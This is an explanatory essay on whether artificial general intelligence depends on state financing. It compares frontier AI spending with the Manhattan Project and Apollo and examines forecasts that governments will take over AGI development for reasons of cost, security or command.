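# Does AGI depend on state financing, and how would national funding change AI research?

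## What does it mean for a state to finance AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. State financing here means public money that pays for its development, whether through grants, contracts, loans, guarantees or share purchases. In 2026, companies build the leading AI systems, mostly with private money, although many people have long expected AGI to require a government's budget, as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing did. It is an open question whether AGI depends on state financing, and how national funding would change the research.

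### What counts as AGI, and as the frontier

The definition above is one of several. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. The 2026 paper proposes scoring a system on ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that beat the median person on all ten would be very different from one that reached the 99th percentile on all ten.

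Other writers define AGI by education or by jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult; on its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses a definition close to the one common in expert surveys, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Anyone who claims that AGI does or doesn't need state financing should specify a definition, because private investors might well fund a system that matches the typical office worker but balk at the cost of one that matches the best specialist in every field.

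Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable systems of the day. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no fixed amount of computing, because the boundary shifts as the technology improves. A frontier company is one that builds such systems. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, names the largest developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Because the boundary shifts, a company has to keep spending to stay at the frontier.

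### What a frontier company spends money on

A state that finances AGI development would mostly be paying for computing. An AI model consists largely of a very long list of learned numbers, its weights. To train one, a company runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips while a program adjusts those numbers, and it then needs more chips to run the model for customers. Epoch AI puts the 2025 expenses of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for computing in research and training, $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch worked from press reports and calls these estimates somewhat speculative. Only a small part of the spending on research computing goes to final training runs, which produce the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain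 and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to final runs and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and other research.

A typical data centre for AI chips with a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, based on the inputs to Epoch AI's cost model. The chips age fast, and in that model the whole data centre costs about $7 billion a year if they last seven years and about $13 billion a year if they last three.

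Some frontier companies own few data centres and rent most of their computing from cloud providers. Public money can therefore help pay for AGI without going to an AI company, by funding a chip factory or a data centre that someone else owns.

### Ways to pay, and who bears the loss

A grant is money given for a stated purpose, and the recipient does not pay it back. If the project fails, the state loses the whole grant, and the recipient loses its time and any resources of its own that it put in. Under a research contract, the state orders particular work, and who bears the loss depends on how the contract is priced. A cost-reimbursement contract requires the state to cover the contractor's allowable costs whether or not the research succeeds. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor promises a result for a set sum and must pay for any overrun.

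A government that buys AI services is paying to use a model that already exists, as a bank or hospital would. The company and its investors have already paid to develop the model, so they bear the loss if it disappoints, and the government can switch to another supplier. Its purchases still help finance the next model by adding to the company's revenue. Committing to buy in advance moves more of the risk to the buyer. Anthropic has made such commitments to its own cloud suppliers, and must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 regardless of use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. A government that signed a similar contract with an AI company would bear the risk that the model never becomes worth using.

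The borrower has to repay a loan, so the company's owners lose first and the state loses only what the company cannot repay. That could still be a lot if the collateral is chips, which lose value quickly. Under a guarantee, a private lender supplies the money and the state promises to repay it if the borrower can't. The state may never spend anything, so guarantees are easy to miss in a count of public spending, but taxpayers would have to cover a bad enough failure. Hindustan Times describes similar private deals, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Under a state guarantee, the treasury would back the debt instead.

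A state that buys shares in a company can lose what it paid, like any other shareholder. Unlike a state that gives a grant, it also gains if the company does well. The US government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The value of that stake rose to as much as $61 billion and then dropped to roughly $41 billion in a selloff, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

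In a state-owned laboratory, the state pays the staff, owns the machines and keeps the model weights, and taxpayers bear the full loss if the work fails. The state may still contract out daily management, as the US Department of Energy does with most of its national laboratories, which universities and companies run.

In practice, a single deal often mixes several kinds of financing. Mint reports that many of the US government's recent investments combine shares with loans and supply agreements. The public can therefore be an owner, lender and customer of the same firm, with different risks in each role.

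Some arrangements look like state financing but are not. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Such a gift would make the state a part-owner without it paying for any AI development. In the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for science with AI, companies are helping to fund the state's programme. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), that three companies are together contributing more than $1 billion, alongside an expected $100 million from the federal budget. Tax relief is harder to place. Epoch's data-centre model sets sales tax at zero because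 most US states exempt the equipment. The public gives up revenue through these exemptions, but tax relief falls outside the definition used here because the state hands over no money.

### Payment, control and secrecy

Public money, government command and strict secrecy don't always go together, although the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, combined all three.

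The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control into custody of the systems, authority over their release, rules on access and the right to make final decisions. A government might hold one of these without the others, for instance by blocking a release while the weights stay on the company's servers. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is the most extreme form of control. People use the term "soft nationalisation" for growing state control over companies that remain privately owned.

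A state can finance a company without controlling it, as the US government has done with Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the common stock and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can still influence Intel, because few managers will ignore a shareholder that also writes the export rules.

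A state can exercise control over a model it did not pay for, as in the mid-2026 dispute over Fable 5, which Anthropic had built at its own expense and judged ready for release. The US government directed that access be temporarily restricted, saying that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad measure. According to the Cairo Review, officials, cloud providers and the company improvised the decision among themselves because no settled rule gave any of them the final say.

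States can also impose secrecy on work they never funded. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, lets the government order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret on national-security grounds. Official secrecy has begun to affect AI too. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement in which companies give the government access to a model before release. The government tests the model on classified benchmarks, which the law restricts to people with a clearance.

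AI companies already keep many secrets without any order from a state. Denain and Wu had to base their comparison on the share-listing documents of two smaller Chinese developers, because AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. A fair estimate of how national funding would affect openness has to start from this existing commercial secrecy.

### Three claims that people run together

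People arguing about AGI and the state often confuse three claims. The first is that state money is necessary to build AGI. The second is a forecast that states will take over AGI development whether or not it needs their money. The third is a recommendation that they do so. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, someone might think that companies can afford to build AGI, expect states to take over anyway after a frightening incident, and regard that takeover as a disaster.

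To test the claim that AGI needs state financing, one would compare the spending still to come with what private investors are willing to provide, and ask whether money is what is scarce. If chips, electricity or ideas hold the work back, public money helps only to the extent that it can buy more of them. Nor does a project's having received public money prove that it needed it, since private investors might have funded it instead. Companies may also need the state for things other than money. The Cairo Review lists chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets among the things for which leading developers need government support. A company that cannot build without a permit for a power line depends on the state, but not on state financing, because the permit costs the treasury almost nothing.

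One company building AGI with private money could refute the claim that AGI depends on state financing. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because private investors would have to give up before the work was finished, and a state would then have to finish it by paying for what they would not.

Company accounts are less useful for judging the forecast than the legal power governments already hold, how they have treated other technologies they thought vital, and what officials do when a company refuses them. The forecast also needs a threshold for what counts as a takeover, and preferably a date. It has already come true if every new reporting rule counts, but if only the seizure of a company counts, it could fail even with officials approving every release and holding a copy of every model's weights.

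A national programme is an effort to build AGI that a government directs and mainly pays for. The recommendation depends on whether such a programme would be more careful than rival companies, who could work in it, what they could publish, and who would command the finished system. Earlier state programmes and the companies' current conduct offer some evidence on these points. But people who agree on all of them may still disagree about the recommendation, because they differ on whether they fear an unaccountable company or an unaccountable government more.

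The purpose of a takeover also matters. Someone who wants the public to share in the profits could be satisfied with non-voting shares. Someone who thinks companies neglect safety research may only want the state to give more grants. Someone who mainly fears that a rival power will steal the model weights wants guards and security clearances at the data centre, and may not much care who owns the company.

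## How closely does AGI development resemble the Manhattan Project and Apollo?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, according to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). Others prefer Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon, as the model. Both comparisons make government funding for AGI seem natural, because a government paid for the bomb and the Moon landing. How useful they are depends on whether AGI needs public money for the same reasons those programmes did.

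### How the US government paid for the bomb

In 1939 and 1940, university scientists funded mainly by private foundations did most of the American research on uranium fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. The first federal funding, in February 1940, was $6,000.

Estimates and funding for the Manhattan Project grew as the physics became clearer. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. That November an American committee estimated that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. President Franklin D. Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, and the final cost was about $2.2 billion. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy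 Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress, gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was roughly fifteen times that, though the project also ran longer than the estimate covered.

Very few people made these decisions. Roosevelt left broad policy to his vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Army Corps of Engineers took over construction in mid-1942, and General Leslie Groves ran the whole project from September. Most of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Patterson (1945), a memorandum from the under secretary of war, explains that the funds came from the Corps of Engineers' budget and from a general fund for "Expediting Production", and that officials mentioned the project to a House subcommittee only in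 secret sessions. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew.

The state paid for and directed the Manhattan Project, but private companies did most of the building. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran it with equipment from Westinghouse and General Electric. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works. Columbia University, the University of California at Berkeley and the University of Chicago housed much of the research. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, puts the total hired at around 610,000 people, many of whom soon left. The bombing of Hiroshima came about two and a half years after full-scale work began in early 1943.

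Science took a small share of the Manhattan Project's money. Of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, about 80% went to plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*).

### How Apollo differed

Apollo was a public, civilian programme from the start. In April 1961, the month the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to a Moon landing. NASA, the civilian space agency, had already studied the idea and could answer quickly. Kennedy then openly asked Congress for a commitment that would "carry very heavy costs", according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years.

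NASA also relied on contractors. North American Aviation built the main spacecraft and one stage of the Saturn V rocket, Boeing and Douglas built the other two stages, Grumman built the lander, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) puts the workforce at 400,000. The first landing came in July 1969, eight years after Kennedy's request. By then spending had been falling for three years, and in 1973 NASA told Congress that it had met the programme's objectives and needed no more money for it.

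### What the programmes cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Rough cost in today's dollars | $32 billion | $145 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

All the figures except those in today's dollars are Stine's. She converted the totals to 2008 dollars with an economy-wide price index. US prices have risen by nearly half since then, so the fourth row is the third multiplied by a little under 1.5.

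The last row divides one year's spending by that year's GDP, the value of everything the country produced. NASA spent $3.0 billion on Apollo in the 1966 budget year, or 0.38% of a US GDP of about $780 billion. For the Manhattan Project, Stine puts peak spending in 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it in 1944. The choice of year barely changes the result, because GDP was close to $220 billion in both. A share of 0.4% means the project spent about $0.9 billion in its peak year, or two-fifths of its total cost.

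Chessen and Martell write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed 0.4% of US GDP annually, which they equate to $100 billion today. The programmes reached that share only at their peaks, and the Manhattan Project averaged about 0.2% over five years. US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so 0.4% is more than $120 billion.

Other methods put Apollo's cost much higher. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* starts from a higher total of $25.8 billion, which includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Adjusted with NASA's own index of aerospace costs, that total is $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* also calculates that Apollo's share of GDP would have equalled $641 billion in 2019. The claim that AGI will cost as much as Apollo could therefore mean $145 billion or $641 billion, depending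 on the method.

### Why private investors did not pay

The lack of private customers, as well as high cost, helps explain why the state paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Investors put money into a project when they expect someone to buy the result, and only a government could lawfully have bought an atomic bomb. Only a government that wanted to beat the Soviets to the Moon would pay for a trip there in the 1960s. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who also say that both programmes served a single government customer and did not need wide adoption by people and firms to succeed.

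The Manhattan Project also had nothing to sell before the bomb was finished. By the end of February 1944, after a year of construction, one of the large machines at Oak Ridge had produced about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, which was useful only as samples for Los Alamos and as feed for the next machine. A private owner would have had to pay a huge wage bill for years with no income.

Even with enough private money, the Manhattan Project could not have bought its materials on the open market. The *General Priorities Program*, part of the Manhattan Project's own records, describes how the project obtained supplies under national controls on wartime production, which Congress had begun in June 1940. Groves got the project a higher priority rating within two days of taking charge. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the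 magnets at Oak Ridge. No private company could have arranged that loan. This reason for state involvement applies much less to Apollo, which ran in peacetime.

DuPont's contract shows how little the Manhattan Project appealed to a company as an investment. Its managers thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, and critics had accused the firm of profiteering in the First World War. DuPont agreed to do the work for its costs plus one dollar, offered all the patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. It had the engineers and organisation the project needed, but the state bore the financial risk.

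### Does AGI have a known route and a finishing line?

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina (c. 2019), argues that physicists had done the hard science before the Manhattan Project began. They knew the principles of fission, so money could go into engineering. No comparable theory of intelligence existed when the paper was written, and a crash programme is a much riskier investment when a field's principles are unknown.

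The atomic bomb looked less certain at the time than it does in hindsight. Groves approved full-scale plants for three production methods, though no one had shown that any of them worked at that scale, and he mostly skipped the pilot plants that would normally have come first. Estimates of how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed doubled in 1942, and in 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would take three times as much as earlier estimated. Still, the physicists knew what quantity they had to estimate, even as their estimates changed.

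The AI side of the argument is also dated. Developers have since found that models improve fairly predictably when trained with more computing and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. A large budget therefore buys progress more dependably than it would have in 2019. But nobody can calculate how much computing AGI requires the way the British committee calculated how much uranium a bomb required. Companies' spending also suggests that they are still searching. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. By contrast, Los Alamos and all other research together took about 8% of the Manhattan Project's money. The comparison is loose, since some of OpenAI's experiments are closer to engineering than to science.

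AGI has a much less clear endpoint than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Everyone at the first bomb test in July 1945 knew that it had worked, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had come home. An AI system might meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. This affects budgets, because Congress could pay for Apollo knowing that the bills would end, whereas a government trying to stay at the AI frontier would have no obvious point at which to stop.

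### Who would buy it?

AI differs most from the bomb in its customers. Companies, public bodies and ordinary people already pay to use AI models, long before anyone agrees that AGI exists. Each model brings in revenue that helps to pay for the next, and investors can look at sales when they decide whether to put in more. Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo had sales to fund its work or guide investors.

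Stine's third case, US government research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis, is closer to AI in this respect. The government spent $118 billion on it between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars, about as much as on the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. People generally regard it as less successful than either. The technology had to sell to private buyers, and the programme was also supposed to protect the environment and widen the range of energy sources. The programme's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. A state that paid for AGI to benefit the whole economy would face similar problems, because it would have to guess what private users wanted and would have several aims that might conflict.

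Energy research may also need public money, even though energy has a private market. Some experts Stine cites think companies would do too little clean energy research without government support, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. The same could be true of AI safety research, but the case is weaker for a chatbot with paying subscribers.

### People, chips and weapons

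The United States had an unusual concentration of talent in the 1940s. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled there, and the war let nearly all the relevant experts work on one goal. Martin and Halina contrast this with AI, where businesses compete for researchers and assign them to different products. AI talent is now fairly concentrated as well, but in a handful of rival companies.

The Manhattan Project also had competing teams. Berkeley, Columbia and the University of Virginia each wanted their method of separating uranium chosen, and Virginia's lost, but one authority could make the winners cooperate. When no single method worked well enough, Groves had one plant enrich the uranium slightly and another enrich it further. Competing AI companies have little reason to hand half-finished work to each other. A national programme could make them do so, which is perhaps the best non-financial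 argument for one. It would remove some competition, though, and Groves needed competition in 1942 to find out which methods were worth pursuing.

Advanced chips resemble uranium-235 and plutonium in that a project fails without enough of them. But the US government had to create the supply of bomb material and owned all of it, while private companies design, make and buy AI chips, and the government controls them mainly by restricting exports. That control is also weaker, because a developer can partly compensate for worse chips. Chessen and Martell note that China can use older chips in greater numbers and run them more efficiently. A bomb-maker cannot compensate for having less than the critical mass, the minimum amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction.

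The comparison is strongest on military value, because governments expect AI to matter in war. Martin and Halina reject most of the analogy but accept that many countries want AI for military power. They see another likeness in what happened to the Manhattan Project's scientists. A group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and warned of an arms race, but the government used it against two cities, and an arms race followed. The people who build AGI may have no more say than those physicists did over how governments use their work.

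AGI's military value gives a state reason to want it, but does not mean the state must fund all of its development. The atomic bomb had no civilian version whose sales could help cover its cost, whereas a defence ministry can buy or adapt an AI model that companies developed largely for other customers.

### The case against a Manhattan Project for AGI

In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the US Defense Department, argue that AGI is a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, as electricity is. They say a country would benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through the economy, so developing it first would not by itself bring a lasting advantage. They think a secret military programme would hinder that spread, because people adopt technologies they trust. Their example is nuclear power,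 which they say lost public trust in the United States through its association with nuclear weapons, despite causing only 11 deaths there in 70 years.

They also doubt that the United States would win the race it started. Frontier AI needs vast data centres and power supplies, and China is very good at building infrastructure quickly. They think secrecy would come too late because the basic methods have been spreading around the world since 2017.

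They object to secrecy and military control, but they support public funding and propose a large federal programme modelled on Apollo, with spending on education, energy supply, shared data, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Apollo is an odd model for this. It was open and civilian, as they say, but it had a single goal and a single customer, and its success didn't depend on anyone outside NASA using its technology. A programme to help small businesses adopt AI has more in common with the agricultural extension services they also mention.

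Martin and Halina offer the electrical grid as a better comparison. The grid began in the private sector, grew piece by piece amid arguments over who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. If AI follows that pattern, the state will play a large role, mostly by making rules.

### Would urgency override the differences?

The best reply to all these objections is that a frightened government may not care about them. Roosevelt backed uranium research in 1939 because he would not risk Hitler alone having the bomb, and Congress paid for Apollo because the Soviet Union seemed to be taking the lead in space. Stine treats a perceived threat as one of the main features the two programmes shared. If a government believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI, it would hardly be reassured by the technology's many civilian uses or its own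 companies' good revenue.

Urgency also changes what a government will pay for. Groves told his scientists that time was worth more than money and that they should pursue several designs at once if none stood out. A private investor would normally wait for evidence before paying for three factories to do the same job. A state in a race might fund speed and duplication that no investor would, even if investors funded everything else.

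Martin and Halina thought that fears about AI were far weaker than the fear of a Nazi bomb had been. That was a fair judgement in 2019, but the commission's recommendation to Congress suggests that some people in Washington now see the stakes differently. Governments can also misjudge a threat. German scientists made little progress towards a bomb during the war, but the Americans did not learn this until 1944, after they had largely built their own factories. A state could likewise spend heavily on AGI in response to a rival programme that was making little progress.

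The reply is a better argument for the forecast that states will step in than for the claim that AGI needs their money. In 1942 the US government had to pay because there was no private atomic industry to take over. Today companies are already developing AI in privately funded data centres. An alarmed government could give them priority for electricity, post guards or forbid a release, all for far less than building its own system would cost.

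### What the comparison says about who will pay

Judging by the two programmes, a state has to pay when it is the only customer and the work earns nothing until it is finished. This describes some AI work, including systems that only an army would use and long-term research that no company expects to sell, but not most frontier development, as long as customers keep paying for each new model. Martin and Halina wrote that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would commit the roughly $30 billion that the Manhattan Project cost in modern money. Anthropic alone has since promised to pay Google more than three times that sum for computing through 2033.

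The state paid for almost all of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, so neither is an example of a government finishing a project that private investors had abandoned, and neither can be used to predict how long private funding for AGI will last. They are also a poor basis for estimating what AGI will cost. The Manhattan Project cost many times its first estimate even though physicists understood how a bomb would work, and nobody understands AGI that well. Spending 0.4% of GDP was enough for the bomb and the Moon landings, but a government would have no particular reason to expect it to be enough for AGI.

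## Why do some people expect states to take over AGI development?

Some people expect states to take over AGI development because they think the last stage will cost more than any company can raise. Others think companies can't protect AGI from spies, or shouldn't control it. Some also want the US government to start a programme before China gets ahead. Only the argument from cost implies that AGI needs state money.

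### The runway argument

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that whether a crash programme would work depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can split it into parts and work on them at the same time. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a series of theoretical insights, each building on the last, and hiring another thousand researchers barely helps. When it is large, separate teams can solve known sub-problems in parallel, so more funding speeds up progress.

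Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. They think the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. The problem had not yet been broken down into tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives. By 1942 physicists had a list of such tasks. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI the "runway", when researchers understand the problem well enough that a huge budget could cut a decade or more of work to a few years.

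The argument for a state takeover then runs as follows:

1. AGI research will at some point reach the runway.
2. Governments that notice will see a chance of a decisive advantage, and will fear that their rivals have noticed too.
3. A project big enough to take that chance would cost more than private investors can supply.
4. So one or more rich states will probably pay for the final stage, and may start suddenly.

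Levin and Maas are more cautious than this outline and treat the conclusion as a plausible danger to prepare for. They support the second step with the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A government might therefore start before it was sure the runway existed. They also don't assume that the government would employ the researchers, since it could secretly fund companies and spread the computing over many sites.

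They distinguish three scenarios. In the one they thought most likely in 2020, the runway lies ahead, because basic discoveries about intelligence are still missing. In another, the field is already on the runway, and adding computing and data to existing methods will be enough. In the last, there is no runway, because a single late discovery makes AGI possible with machines that already exist. A state would then have nothing to buy in advance, and whoever made the discovery would reach AGI first.

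People who expect states to take over AGI development think it is unlikely that AGI can be built without large-scale engineering, because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed it. But these examples are famous because they were large projects. A list of discoveries that needed little money would have supported the opposite conclusion.

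### Is the cost really out of private reach?

Levin and Maas base the size of a runway project on peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, about 0.4% of GDP. For the United States in 2020, that was roughly $80 billion a year. Ordinary big science costs far less. The Large Hadron Collider averaged about $475 million a year during construction, and Levin and Maas expected the ITER fusion reactor to average just under $2 billion. Their nearest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, at about $16 billion a year over its lifetime.

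They also define a runway project as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they judge "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". The two definitions implied similar thresholds in 2020, but they no longer do. Ten times Anthropic's estimated expenses for 2025 is nearly $100 billion, and a hundred times is nearly $1 trillion. Companies can reach a fixed threshold of $80 billion a year by growing, but they can never reach one that is always at least ten times their current spending, which would make the third premise true by definition.

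Levin and Maas list signs that the runway has arrived:

- Researchers can name the sub-problems that would add up to AGI.
- They know how performance improves with computing, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare individual insights.
- Researchers have several possible ways round each obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies and governments behave as if they know what to do with far more money.

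In 2020 the last sign suggested that the field was not on a runway, since no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. The size of Anthropic's computing contract with Google now suggests that it is. Scaling laws also supply part of the link between resources and performance. But there is no agreed list of sub-problems whose solution would amount to AGI, and a company may buy computing to serve customers. If the field is on a runway, companies are already racing towards AGI with mostly private money, which contradicts the third premise, that they couldn't do so.

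A frightened government may step in even if companies could pay for AGI themselves. It may also act too early. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI. They think DARPA wrongly believed that research was far enough along for a large project to succeed.

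### Aschenbrenner's case from security and command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a takeover in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, one of a series of essays, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and superintelligence will decide wars.
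2. Private companies can't protect it from a determined foreign intelligence service, and no chief executive should have sole command of it.
3. Only a government can provide the security and a legitimate chain of command.
4. Officials will realise this once AI does something frightening, or once they find that China has infiltrated the laboratories.
5. So the US government will take charge.

None of these steps depends on a shortage of money. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he gives the size of the investment as one reason Congress would have to be involved. But he also expected AI to be earning large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, which suggests that private investment would continue. He writes that security alone is in some sense enough to make a government project necessary. Even if companies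 could pay for everything, he would still want the state to guard and command the system. His essay therefore supports the forecast of a takeover, but not the claim that AGI depends on state financing.

Aschenbrenner insists that he is predicting a government takeover rather than recommending one. Yet most of his essay explains why a government would be needed, and governments often fail to do what is needed. To show that the US government could act in time, he cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when US officials seemed oblivious until March 2020 and Congress then approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. This is good evidence that Washington can move suddenly, but weaker evidence for a takeover, because the government mostly sent out money and bought vaccines from manufacturers that stayed private.

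His historical examples have the same limitation. He cites the B-29 bomber, which Boeing built in partnership with the military and which cost more than the Manhattan Project, as well as radar, satellites and rockets. In cases like Boeing's, the state paid a private manufacturer and told it what to build, but did not take over an industry that private investors had already built. An estimate of the odds of a takeover should count every militarily important technology, including those that governments left in private hands, because starting from the atomic bomb makes a takeover look more normal than it is.

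Aschenbrenner expects the state to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He doesn't predict a military seizure of the laboratories, and his forecast could come true without the state owning any AI company. He points out that companies would still have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since US companies make parts for nuclear weapons but aren't allowed to possess a finished one.

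His argument about command is harder to dismiss. He says that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Few people would want one executive to control a decisive weapon. But he also notes that an executive attempting a coup might not need employees' cooperation, because AI would by then do most of their work. The same would be true of a president whose AI systems had replaced the officers and officials who might have refused. Government command would not solve that problem without new checks to replace the human ones.

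### What it takes to guard the weights

How much state help security requires depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at each level could probably stop most attacks of the following kinds:

1. Amateur attempts.
2. Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers.
3. Attacks by criminal syndicates, and theft by insiders.
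4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. Operations to which the very best of those agencies give top priority.

RAND thought the fifth level was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can encrypt its weights and limit access to them, but it can't consult secret intelligence about a foreign service's plans, check its staff against classified records, or defend a data centre with armed forces. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and to work in rooms designed for classified information.

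A company can need this help without needing the state's money or being owned by the state. Defence contractors already protect military secrets while remaining private, and an AI company could pay for most of its own protection. Heavy security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind, but a rule requiring it of every developer would deal with that problem at little public cost.

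In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin wants a rule of this kind, which would require companies to prevent the theft of model weights before they train more powerful models. Late in 2026 he called it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from US companies, perhaps giving it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. He shares Aschenbrenner's fear but thinks legislation could address it without a government project.

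### Calls for a US programme

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a Manhattan Project for AGI first among its ten key recommendations. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, though the Commission can only advise.

The proposal is less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The Commission wants Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wants items that AI needs to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, which suppliers must fill before others. The rating would help these companies get scarce equipment, much as Groves's priority rating helped the bomb project. Developers outside the programme might then wait longer for the same chips.

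The Commission does not specify an amount of funding. It also sets two different targets, defining AGI both as matching or exceeding human ability in every field of thought and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that meets the second definition could cost much more to build.

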